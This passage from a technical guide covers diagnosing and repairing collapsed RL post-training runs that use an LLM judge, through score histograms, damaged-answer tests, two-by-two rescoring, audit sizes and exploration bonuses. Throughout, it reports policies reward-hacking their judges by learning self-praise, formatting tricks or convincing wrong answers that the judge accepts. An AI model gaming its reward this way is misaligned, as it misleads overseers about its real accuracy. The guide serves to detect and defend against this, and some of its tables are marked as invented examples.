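Another model-judged benchmark may not reveal the problem either. After the policy was trained on instruction-following data with the self-praise bonus, its score on a strict test of instruction following fell from 31.7 to 23.7, while its score on Arena-Hard, where a model compares answers, rose from 10.3 to 10.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's judge also favored the habits the policy had learned.

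Testing on held-out prompts does not show whether the policy is exploiting the judge if the same judge scores them. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), reward on held-out prompts rose along with training reward, which is good evidence that the policy had not merely adapted to its training prompts. But a policy that had learned to exploit the judge could produce the same pattern, and the paper acknowledges that it has no independent human check of the judge.

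The problem also occurs with rewards that programs compute. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about such rewards, mentions a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

The loss is even less informative. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so the advantages in each group sum to zero. At the start of an update, the part of the loss that depends on scores is therefore about zero whether the scores are informative, random or identical. DPO's loss starts at ln 2 (about 0.69) and falls as the policy separates the preferred answers from the rejected ones. It can also fall when the pairs are labelled at random, because a large model can memorise them.

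Monitoring the advantages gives more information. In *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained agents to operate phone screens and found that the share of advantages within 0.01 of zero rose from 14% early in training to 48% later. They also show that when all the answers in a group get the same score, the remaining penalty pulls the policy back towards the starting model.

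But this measure misses near-ties, because normalisation gives them full-sized advantages. The raw scores show the problem at once.

### Recording a baseline

A high share of scores at one value is a reason to investigate, but some judges score that way before any training. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared five judges on answers that people had also scored. DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of the answers 5 out of 5. GPT-4o tended to give 4s, and Mistral-Small gave 4s more often than the human graders. If half of a judge's scores are 5s during training, this could therefore be a large change for GPT-4o but no change for DeepSeek-V3.

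The baseline histogram has to use the same prompt as the run. Listing the rubric's scores from 5 down to 1 instead of from 1 up to 5 changed 24% of GPT-4o's scores and 46% of Qwen3-8B's on one benchmark. Adding a reference answer marked 5 changed 46% of GPT-4o's scores. Reordering the rubric mostly preserved the histogram's overall shape, except for Qwen3-8B, but adding reference answers often changed it.

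Scores can also cluster at the start of a run because the judge's prompt is vague. In *CogEvol* (2026), a judge scored educational web pages using a prompt that didn't describe an ordinary or a good page. A baseline model's pages averaged above 0.84, and nearly all fell in a narrow band. The team revised the prompt by checking the score distribution on held-out pages, then checked that the new scores agreed with human ratings. The comparison with human ratings matters because a prompt that spread scores at random would also make the distribution wider.

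Keeping the baseline answers as well as their scores is useful because the judge can score the same answers again later. If its score distribution for them has shifted upward, as happened in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, better answers cannot be the reason.

### Sorting groups automatically

RACE handles each rollout group according to its spread, ties and variety. The sorting rules are below, with starting thresholds on a scale of 0 to 1.

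1. A group has too little spread if its standard deviation is at most 0.03 or its tie rate is at least 70%.
2. If such a group also has low variety on both measures, RACE blames the policy and drops the group.
3. If the answers in such a group do vary, RACE blames the rubric. The group doesn't update the policy, but it can supply a pair of answers for training the rubric generator.
4. Every other group counts as informative and updates the policy.

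This needs no further calls to the judge, and it helps show whether a group with uniform scores contains eight near-copies or eight different answers. The two cases need to be handled differently.

The published thresholds can misclassify a group. Suppose seven answers score 0.9 and one scores 0.1. The standard deviation is 0.26, which is plenty of spread, but 21 of the 28 pairs tie. Because of this 75% tie rate, RACE treats the group as a failure of the rubric. If the low-scoring answer is in fact bad, the policy loses a useful example.

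RACE's threshold for variety may be too low. Eight identical answers with no internal repetition have a trigram ratio of 1/8 (0.125), which is above RACE's floor of 0.05. RACE therefore counts the group as varied and attributes the uniform scores to the rubric, even though all eight answers are the same text. The group would fall below the floor only if each answer also repeated itself heavily.

RACE then adjusts the thresholds for spread and ties so that it holds back about 20% of groups. This makes sense for keeping batches full, but it makes the share of groups held back useless for detecting that a run is getting worse, because that share is kept constant. Zero-variance groups always fail the first rule, and they made up 24.5% of groups in the RACE run, which is above the target. If that share held throughout, the adjustment would keep relaxing both thresholds until they caught little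 except exact ties. Operators who use these measures for monitoring should set the thresholds early in the run and keep them fixed.

A more serious gap is that RACE classifies a group as informative whenever its scores differ enough, without checking whether the better answers score higher. If a judge gives 0.9 to long wrong answers and 0.3 to short correct ones, the group still counts as informative, and the policy learns to write long wrong answers. Measures of spread and variety cannot detect this kind of error.

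Like RACE's switching trigger, the sorting rules also mistake success for failure, since they blame the rubric when eight different answers are equally good.

### Finding the cause

Uniform high scores have four main causes, and a run can have more than one at a time.

- All the answers are good.
- The judge scores everything high.
- The answers to each prompt are nearly identical.
- The policy has found wrong answers that the judge accepts.

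The tests below need the current judge and answers, the saved early ones, and a set of audit questions with known solutions.

1. Compare the current histogram with the baseline. If the judge already gave most answers the same score before training, the run has not caused the clustering. Do this before interpreting any measure of consistency, since a judge that gives everything a 5 is perfectly consistent. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026) likewise flags degenerate judges before drawing conclusions from its stability measures.
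2. Measure variety in the flat groups. If the answers are nearly identical, even an excellent judge would give them equal scores.
3. Damage some of the current answers and score them again. A judge that accepts nearly all the damaged versions has become lenient across the board.
4. Check the current answers against the hidden anchor. This gives the policy's accuracy and shows how many wrong answers the judge accepts.
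5. Score the old and the new answers with both the old and the new judge. This shows whether the answers changed, the judge changed, or both.

#### Scoring damaged answers

The damage should make a good answer clearly worse without changing its length or tone. In a mathematics solution, the operator could change a number halfway through and carry the error to the end. Answers known to be correct are the best starting point, because adding an error to a wrong answer may not make it deserve a lower score.

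*Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) uses three measures for altered inputs that also suit the damage test: the average drop in score, the rank correlation between the original and altered scores, and the share of items whose scores drop by more than two points. A drop is the correct response in the damage test, whereas in that paper a drop after names are anonymised shows that the judge depends on recognising them.

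The average score drop can hide large differences between answers. If 10 of 100 damaged answers lose four points and the other 90 lose nothing, the average drop is 0.4. The judge might look slightly insensitive to all damage when it detects one kind and misses every other kind.

A judge can also pass this test and still accept the policy's own mistakes, because training may have pushed the policy towards mistakes the judge misses. The test is even weaker for a judge trained on deliberately damaged answers, such as the reward model in *Cooper* or the trained judge in *Correct Is Not Enough*, because it may recognise little beyond the kinds of damage it saw in training.

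#### The two-by-two test

Rescoring requires old and new answers to the same prompts, and the original judge with its original judging prompt, because a different judging prompt could change the scores by itself. If one model serves as both policy and judge, the old judge is an early checkpoint. In systems such as RACE, where the rubrics change but the judge's weights don't, the old judge is the frozen model with the old rubrics.

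The following numbers are invented. In each case the policy started at 50% accuracy, and the old judge accepted 96% of its correct answers and 24% of its wrong ones, for an overall acceptance rate of 60%. The middle columns show how many answers each judge accepts.

| Cause | Old judge, old answers | Old judge, new answers | New judge, old answers | New judge, new answers | New accuracy | Damaged answers accepted | Trigram ratio |
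|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers are good | 60% | 92% | 60% | 92% | 95% | 10% | 0.55 |
| The judge scores everything high | 60% | 60% | 94% | 94% | 50% | 91% | 0.55 |
| Answers are nearly identical | 60% | 85% | 60% | 85% | 85% | 10% | 0.13 |
| The judge accepts convincing wrong answers | 60% | 93% | 60% | 93% | 50% | 15% | 0.55 |

A lenient judge is the easiest cause to identify. It accepts far more of the old answers than the old judge did, and it also accepts most damaged answers. An operator can check both without any true answers.

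The trigram ratio shows when answers are nearly identical. In this example the policy has also improved, so the high scores are mostly deserved. For about 15% of prompts, all eight answers still get similarly low scores, so the policy learns nothing from those groups either.

Without the hidden anchor, a run that produces good answers is almost impossible to tell apart from one that produces convincing wrong answers. In both, acceptance follows the same pattern, the wording varies equally, and the judge rejects most damaged answers. Only accuracy differs, at 95% in the first and 50% in the second. For essays or advice, where no answer key exists, people have to judge a sample. Judges from other model families are a poor substitute because they also accepted the wrong answers in Zhou's experiments.

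When both the judge and the answers have changed, it helps to repeat the test on wrong answers alone. These numbers are also invented.

| Share of wrong answers accepted | Old answers | New answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 30% | 60% |
| New judge | 45% | 85% |

Acceptance rises by 55 points in total. The new answers raise it by 30 points when the old judge scores them, and the new judge raises it by 15 when it scores the old answers. The remaining 10 points appear only when both change, so the answers account for 30 to 40 points and the judge for 15 to 25. Most of the rise here comes from the wrong answers becoming more convincing, as Zhou found by rescoring with the judge from before training.

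### How many labelled answers an audit needs

Discrimination is a difference between two rates, so random error in either of them affects it. If the judge accepts a share t of n₁ correct answers and a share f of n₂ wrong ones, the standard error of discrimination is

√[t(1 − t)/n₁ + f(1 − f)/n₂]

Suppose discrimination falls from 0.3 to 0.1 because f rises from 0.65 to 0.85 while t stays at 0.95. The table shows roughly how many labelled answers each of two audits needs for an 80% chance of detecting this fall at the 5% significance level.

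| Policy's accuracy | Labelled answers per audit |
|---|---|
| 20% | 180 |
| 50% | 180 |
| 90% | 720 |
| 95% | 1,410 |

Accurate policies need larger audits because they produce few wrong answers. At 95% accuracy, 180 answers would include about nine wrong ones, too few to estimate how often the judge accepts them. The operator can add wrong answers from an earlier checkpoint or another model, but these may be easier to recognise than the current policy's mistakes.

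The number of answers each audit needs also depends on the judge's starting rates, because rates near 0.5 are harder to estimate than rates near 0 or 1. If t falls from 0.65 to 0.55 while f rises from 0.35 to 0.45, discrimination again falls from 0.3 to 0.1, but each audit needs about 370 answers, half of them correct.

If the operator measures the starting discrimination on thousands of answers, the baseline is precise enough that each later audit of a policy with 50% accuracy needs only about 100 answers.

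Small audits mostly miss a fall of this size. With 20 correct and 20 wrong answers per audit, and the rates used for the table, the chance of detecting it is about 27%. The results of such audits can also be unstable. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* used 40 labelled items, and when the researchers resampled them, the collapsed Mistral judge crossed the alarm threshold only 51% of the time, but the clustering of its scores was far from any boundary. Verma describes a similar problem with an evaluation of 36 examples, where the ranking of the results changed when the evaluation was expanded to 500.

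These calculations assume that the answers are independent, which usually means taking one answer per question. If the judge's decisions to accept or reject answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.3, eight answers provide about as much information as 2.6 independent ones.

Rescoring the fixed set takes fewer labels because each answer serves as its own comparison. If the judge changes its verdict on six wrong answers, all from rejection to acceptance, the chance of a result this one-sided without a real trend is about 3%. A 20-point rise in the share of wrong answers accepted would produce, on average, six such changes among 30 wrong answers. Zhou's Gemma runs used the same 256 questions before and after training. A paired test gave p-values below 0.00001 for the three runs that inflated and 0.09 for one of the two that did not.

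#### Setting alarms

Frequent audits make false alarms more likely. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Requiring two alarms in a row, or using a stricter level for each test, reduces that chance but delays the warning.

The choice of threshold can also shift the apparent start of the problem by many steps. Wang, Hao and colleagues dated the start of exploitation by combining the gap between the total reward and the plain rubric score with how often the planted feature appeared in high-scoring answers. Across the 12 pairs of thresholds they tried, the estimated start for a policy that learned to exploit a formatting bonus ranged from step 301 to step 443.

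The second sign also works in ordinary runs without true answers. An operator can track how often high-scoring answers contain self-praise, stock phrases or unusual formatting. A sudden rise is worth investigating, even if the feature turns out to be harmless. This only covers features that someone thought to track, so the operator should also log the full text of prompts and answers for later reading.

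No single audit interval suits every run. In Wang, Hao and colleagues' experiments, exploitation began as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. On the instruction-following data, features that tended to appear in good answers from the start led to earlier exploitation. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* reports collapses at around step 40, so auditing every 100 steps would have missed their start. It is sensible to compute the label-free measures at every step, audit the hidden anchor at regular intervals, and run an extra audit whenever the label-free measures move sharply.

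Tests before training help to choose a judge but do not replace these audits. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang screened eight measurements of the untrained setup as predictors of how far exploitation would go. The best measurement had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the outcome on the eight screening runs, compared with 0.76 for the judge's starting AUC. On three new judges, that measurement did no better than the AUC. Three judges are too few to show which predictor is better, since even a random one would rank them correctly one time in six.

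## Repairing a collapsed run

Once an audit has found why the scores became uniform, the operator has to decide what to restore and what to change. Restoring an earlier checkpoint undoes the damage but doesn't remove its cause, so a run restarted with the same settings will probably fail again.

| Cause | What to restore | What to change before restarting |
|---|---|---|
| The judge scores everything high | An earlier judge | The judge's training objective or update schedule |
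| The policy has found wrong answers that the judge accepts | An earlier policy | The evidence the judge uses |
| The answers to each prompt are nearly identical | An earlier policy | The strength of exploration |
| All the answers are good | Nothing | The prompts or the criteria |

### Restoring the judge

The judge to restore is the latest saved one that can still tell the current policy's right answers from its wrong ones. Testing it only on old answers is not enough. In Zhou's loop, even the judge from before training accepted most of the policy's new mistakes, so restoring that judge alone would have repaired little. When the policy's answers have changed as well as the judge, both models usually have to be rolled back.

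If one model is both policy and judge, the operator can load an early checkpoint as a separate, frozen judge and keep the current policy. Sarr's periodic resets, which moved the judge back towards its starting weights, are a milder version of this repair.

The restored judge then has to rescore everything that the drifted judge scored and that training will use again, including stored preference pairs, answers waiting in a buffer, and pairs set aside for training the next judge. Otherwise, training on the old scores will reintroduce the drifted judge's preferences.

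### Choosing a policy checkpoint

Mean reward is a poor way to choose the best checkpoint because it comes from the judge that failed. Accuracy on single attempts can also mislead. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 competition problems, chosen so that the model's initial majority answer was wrong on about half of them. They rewarded the most common answer in each group of eight. After 200 steps, between 66% and 79% of the problems that had started with varied answers had collapsed onto one answer.

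| Model | Correct on a single attempt | Correct at least once in 32 attempts | Correct when a separate model picks from 32 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 35.4% | 81.6% | 60.3% |
| After 200 steps | 48.1% | 56.1% | 52.6% |
| After 200 steps with an exploration bonus | 36.5% | 71.0% | 56.9% |

For choosing which model to restart from, the share of problems solved at least once is a more useful measure than accuracy on single attempts, which would favor the collapsed model. Training can only strengthen answers that the policy still writes, and the collapsed model had stopped producing correct answers to many problems it could once solve occasionally. The model from before training also did best when a separate model picked the answer, although its lead over the model trained with the bonus could be due to chance.

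Alarms are triggered only after the damage has begun, and later still if two audits have to fail first. The search for a checkpoint to restore should therefore start at one saved before any of the measures changed, not at the last one before the alarm.

Picking the checkpoint with the best audit score also overstates its accuracy. If ten checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 55% and each gets its own audit of 200 answers, the best one will typically score about 60%. A second set of labelled questions, not used in the choice, gives a less biased estimate.

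### Adding exploration to a narrowed policy

If no good checkpoint survives, the operator can try to make the current policy's answers more varied. Hwang and Hwang analyse when this works for rewards based on agreement among a policy's own answers. In their theory, a collapsed policy gives one answer most of the probability, regardless of how a judge scores that answer. They use "exploration" for any term in the reward or loss that keeps the policy spread over several answers.

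In the simplest case, exploration pulls the probabilities of n possible answers closer together, and a coefficient sets how strongly. There are three regimes.

- Below 1/n, only collapsed policies are stable.
- Above n/(4(n − 1)), only varied policies are stable.
- Between these boundaries, both are stable, and the starting policy decides the outcome.

The middle range exists because rewarding agreement helps a leading answer stay ahead. If ten answers are about equally likely, their rewards are similar, and a small coefficient is enough to keep their probabilities level. Once one answer has half the probability, only a coefficient above the upper boundary can end its lead.

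Hwang and Hwang tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 64 multiple-choice questions, each with ten options. The model answered with a single letter, so they could compute the exact probability of every answer. They prepared a varied version and a collapsed version of the model. The most likely letter had an average probability of 11% in the varied version and 99.8% in the collapsed one. For groups of 16, the theoretical boundaries are 0.0875 and 0.243.

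They then changed the coefficient slowly over 900 steps. As it rose, the collapsed version became varied at 0.243 in three runs and 0.240 in the fourth. As it fell, the varied version stayed varied until the coefficient reached 0.103 to 0.119. Between roughly 0.12 and 0.24, therefore, the model stayed in whichever state it was already in.

This also affects the choice of checkpoint. The coefficient needed to keep the policy varied rises with the leading answer's initial share.

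| Leading answer's share at the start | Coefficient needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.088 |
| 20% | 0.156 |
| 30% | 0.204 |
| 50% or more | 0.243 |

The figures apply to this test and assume the other nine answers are equally likely. Restarting from a checkpoint where no answer yet dominates reduces the exploration the run needs.

#### A bonus for rare answers

The exploration bonus in the competition experiment rewards answers that are rare in their group. The bonus equals a coefficient times −ln(the share of the group that gave the same answer).

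In a group of 64 answers where 63 agree and one differs, the majority reward gives 1 to each of the 63 and 0 to the other. Before the coefficient is applied, the differing answer's bonus is larger by ln 63, or 4.14. Its total reward is therefore higher once the coefficient exceeds 1/4.14, or 0.241.

That calculation assumes the bonus is added to the reward before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If the program adds it afterwards, the division has already enlarged the majority's lead. The standard deviation of 63 ones and a zero is 0.124, so the lead grows from 1 to 8.06, and the bonus needs a coefficient of 1.946 to overcome it. In a varied group the standard deviation is larger, so the lead grows less, and a coefficient of 0.780 is enough to prevent collapse when there are ten possible answers.

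The same ten-option questions, now with the majority reward, confirmed the difference. Each row covers two runs from each start.

| Group size | Bonus added | Coefficient | Likeliest letter's share after a varied start | Result of a collapsed start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | After the division | 1.342 | 43% to 47% | Stayed collapsed |
| 64 | After the division | 0.974 | 50% to 51% | Stayed collapsed |
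| 16 | Before the division | 0.462 | 64% to 74% | Released within 240 steps |
| 64 | Before the division | 0.302 | 79% to 80% | Released within 80 steps |

When the bonus was added after the division, releasing the collapsed version required a coefficient of 1.907 for groups of 16 and 2.433 for groups of 64. A setting that prevented collapse can therefore fail to reverse it.

A bonus for rare answers does nothing if the policy has collapsed so deeply that it never writes one. In the collapsed version, the typical chance of any other letter was about 2 in 100 million, so only about one in three million groups of 16 answers would include a different letter. The policy's answers to most questions could change only because those questions shared parameters with the others, and a policy with a single task would not have that help.

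Releasing a policy from collapse also does not restore what it had learned. This kind of exploration treats all answers alike and, in the theory, never changes their order, so a wrong answer that was most likely stays most likely. In the ten-option test, the strongest bonus left the most likely letter at 20% to 22%, not far from the 10% of an even guess. Hwang and Hwang say their results do not show how to repair a collapsed model. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint is usually better, because that checkpoint still has the knowledge the collapsed policy lost.

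On the competition problems, applying a coefficient of 0.6 before the division kept collapse to at most 2% of the problems counted, while applying it after the division left 62% to 77% collapsed. Two runs with larger coefficients stopped giving answers in the required format, and nearly every attempt ran to the length limit. None of these runs began from a collapsed policy, so they are evidence only about prevention.

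### When the answers are good

If the audit finds that the answers really are good, the loop has run out of useful prompts. The operator can stop or continue with harder prompts. A policy that solves a problem 95% of the time gets all eight answers right in 66% of groups. At a success rate of 80% this falls to 17%, and at 50% it is below 1%. Most groups therefore stay useful when the policy solves the problems between 20% and 80% of the time.

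Finer criteria help only if the answers still differ in a way that matters. Before using new criteria, the operator should ask people to compare some of the answers blind. If the people have no consistent preference, a rubric that scores the answers differently is probably rewarding something irrelevant.

Uniform groups can become more common even with good checkpoints. In an ordinary GRPO run on mathematics problems with known answers, the share of training steps with no variation in reward rose from 53.6% early on to 61.8% late in the run (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *EP-GRPO*).

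### Making uniform groups useful again

Several methods try to recover a learning signal from these groups. Their evidence comes mostly from tasks where a program grades the answers correctly.

#### Discarding and resampling

The simplest method drops uniform groups. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and *EVOLM* also sample replacements until the batch is full. If 90% of groups are uniform, filling a batch takes ten times the usual sampling, and if every group is uniform, the batch never fills.

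#### Virtual samples

AVSPO, a method from He and colleagues, needs less compute. When too many groups in a batch are uniform, it adds invented scores to those groups before calculating the advantages. The invented scores have no answers attached, so the policy trains only on real answers.

If all eight answers score 1, AVSPO might add one virtual score of 0.5. The mean then falls to 0.944, the standard deviation becomes 0.157, and each real answer gets an advantage of 0.35. If all eight score 0, one virtual score of 0.1 gives each real answer an advantage of −0.35. AVSPO adds more virtual scores when more of the batch is uniform, but never more than the number of real answers.

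The team compared the methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training for 500 steps on problems of medium difficulty.

| Method | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Sampling cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.8% | 86.3% | |
| GRPO | 65.0% | 65.3% | 1.0 |
| Dropping uniform groups | 67.1% | 66.2% | 1.0 |
| DAPO's resampling | 68.3% | 65.8% | 1.8 |
| AVSPO | 74.1% | 69.7% | 1.0 |

AVSPO did best among the trained models, but every method left GSM8K accuracy far below its starting level. Part of AVSPO's advantage on that benchmark is therefore that it lowered accuracy less than the other methods did.

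It also helps more with groups of all-wrong answers than with groups of all-correct ones. In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, adding virtual scores only to all-wrong groups raised accuracy from 58.6% to 63.2%, while adding them only to all-correct groups raised it to 60.8%. A collapsed judge gives high scores to all the answers in a group, and the method helped less with such groups even when the grader was correct.

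#### Learning from saturated problems

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied only that case in *Save Your Saturated Data*. They kept about 4,300 mathematics problems that the starting model had answered correctly in all eight attempts, then tried changing the prompts, answers, rewards or advantages. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
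| Before training | 28.15 | 35.76 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 28.93 | 38.74 |
| Rephrased prompts | 27.41 | 37.35 |
| Higher sampling temperature | 29.74 | 38.05 |
| Added score from a reward model | 29.62 | 40.24 |
| Three zero scores added to each group | 30.70 | 35.87 |
| Deliberately wrong solutions | 31.53 | 41.22 |

The best method prompted the policy to write two incorrect solutions and grouped them with six correct ones. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the gain over GRPO was smaller, with the score rising from 24.97 to 25.63. The method also helped when only 40% of the training problems were saturated, raising the average from 37.97 to 39.78.

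Ordinary GRPO also improved on these problems, probably because many were not permanently saturated. A model that solves a problem 90% of the time still gets all eight attempts right in 43% of groups, and may fail on a later attempt.

The wrong solutions needed wrong reasoning as well as wrong final answers. When Yang and colleagues replaced only the final answers in correct solutions, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 33.38, worse than before training. GRPO applies one advantage to the whole solution, so training penalised the sound reasoning along with the false answer.

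They also tested whether larger advantages would help by adding different numbers of zero scores to groups of eight correct answers.

| Zeros added | Advantage of each correct answer | Average for Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 38.74 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 36.60 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 32.90 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 35.87 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 32.36 |

Increasing the number of zeros from one to eight nearly tripled the advantage, but every version did worse than ordinary GRPO. All eight correct answers still received the same advantage, so the larger update gave the policy no way to distinguish them.

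This result seems to conflict with AVSPO's gains, since both methods add invented scores. The difference may come from the training problems. AVSPO's also produced mixed and all-wrong groups, whereas Yang and colleagues trained only on saturated problems. The effect also depends on the model, since adding three zeros did help Qwen3-1.7B. Adding invented scores is therefore an uncertain repair, even when the grader is right.

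### When the judge is blind

These methods are even harder to justify when the judge cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones. With a correct grader, eight successes on one problem are informative because the policy could have failed. Reinforcing all eight answers makes correct solutions more likely and the mistakes the policy might have made less likely.

A judge that accepts everything removes that contrast. AVSPO would give every answer the same positive advantage, right or wrong. The probabilities of all possible answers must sum to 1, so rewarding every answer equally raises none of them on average. But each group contains only a few answers, so the policy still shifts toward the ones it happened to sample. Over many steps, these chance shifts could further narrow the range of answers it gives.

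A bonus for rare answers has a different fault. Suppose eight answers all score 5 and seven of them agree. Only the bonus now varies, so when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the odd answer gets a full-sized advantage even with a bonus coefficient of 0.01. Adding the bonus before the division is good advice when the scores still vary, but here it lets a tiny bonus control the whole update. If the seven were correct, training pushes the policy away from the right answer.

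EP-GRPO takes its signal from how far the policy has moved from a reference model. When all the scores in a group are high, it favours the words the policy has become more certain about. With a blind judge, this would strengthen habits the policy acquired during the collapse.

Deliberately wrong solutions add some outside information, since the instruction to make a mistake labels them without the judge's help. But the program has to assign their low scores, because a judge that can't tell right from wrong would accept them too. The supposedly good solutions also need checking. At 20% accuracy, about five of the six in each group would be wrong, and training would reinforce them. The judge has to be able to tell right answers from wrong ones again before any of these methods can be trusted to improve the answers.

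### One run from alarm to restart

The numbers in this example are invented. A policy generates a group of eight answers to each math word problem. A separate judge scores them without reference answers and is updated every ten policy steps. At step 600, 70% of groups have uniformly high scores, up from 25% at step 200. The operator stops updating both models and audits three saved policies.

The policy's wording and final answers are as varied as before, so it has not narrowed. Accuracy was 55% at step 200, 57% at step 400 and 50% at step 600, so the high scores don't reflect better answers. Rescoring the wrong answers shows what changed.

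| Share of wrong answers accepted | Policy at step 200 | Policy at step 400 | Policy at step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge from step 200 | 25% | 30% | 62% |
| Judge from step 600 | 55% | 60% | 88% |

The judge has become more lenient, and the policy's mistakes have become more convincing. If the operator restored only the judge, it would still accept 62% of wrong answers. The operator therefore restores the judge from step 200 and the policy from step 400, after checking that this policy solves about as many problems in eight attempts as the one from step 200.

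The policy can still exploit a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers, so the restart needs a different reward. The operator tests whether the judge can solve the problems itself, without seeing the policy's answers. It solves 91% of the problems the policy gets wrong, so rewarding only answers that match the judge's own should limit false acceptances to about 9% of wrong answers. The operator freezes the judge, deletes the old scores and resets the optimiser, whose running averages still reflect the bad updates.

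Before trusting the restarted run, the operator checks four things.

1. Before the first update, the new reward accepts few wrong answers and most correct ones from the step-400 policy. Enough groups contain both outcomes to support training.
2. The run continues beyond step 600, with an audit of 200 fresh answers every 50 steps. The first run also looked healthy at step 400, so a short trial would prove little.
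3. False acceptances stay near the limit. With 57% accuracy, an audit contains about 86 wrong answers, of which the judge should accept no more than about eight. More than 16 would be about three standard deviations too many, and the run should stop.
4. Accuracy rises on questions that played no part in choosing the checkpoint. Zhou's blind-solving reward prevented inflation without improving the policy, so honest scores alone do not justify continuing.

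The operator then repeats the restart with other random seeds. If the repaired recipe still failed as often as Zhou's Gemma loop, four clean runs in a row would happen less than 3% of the time.
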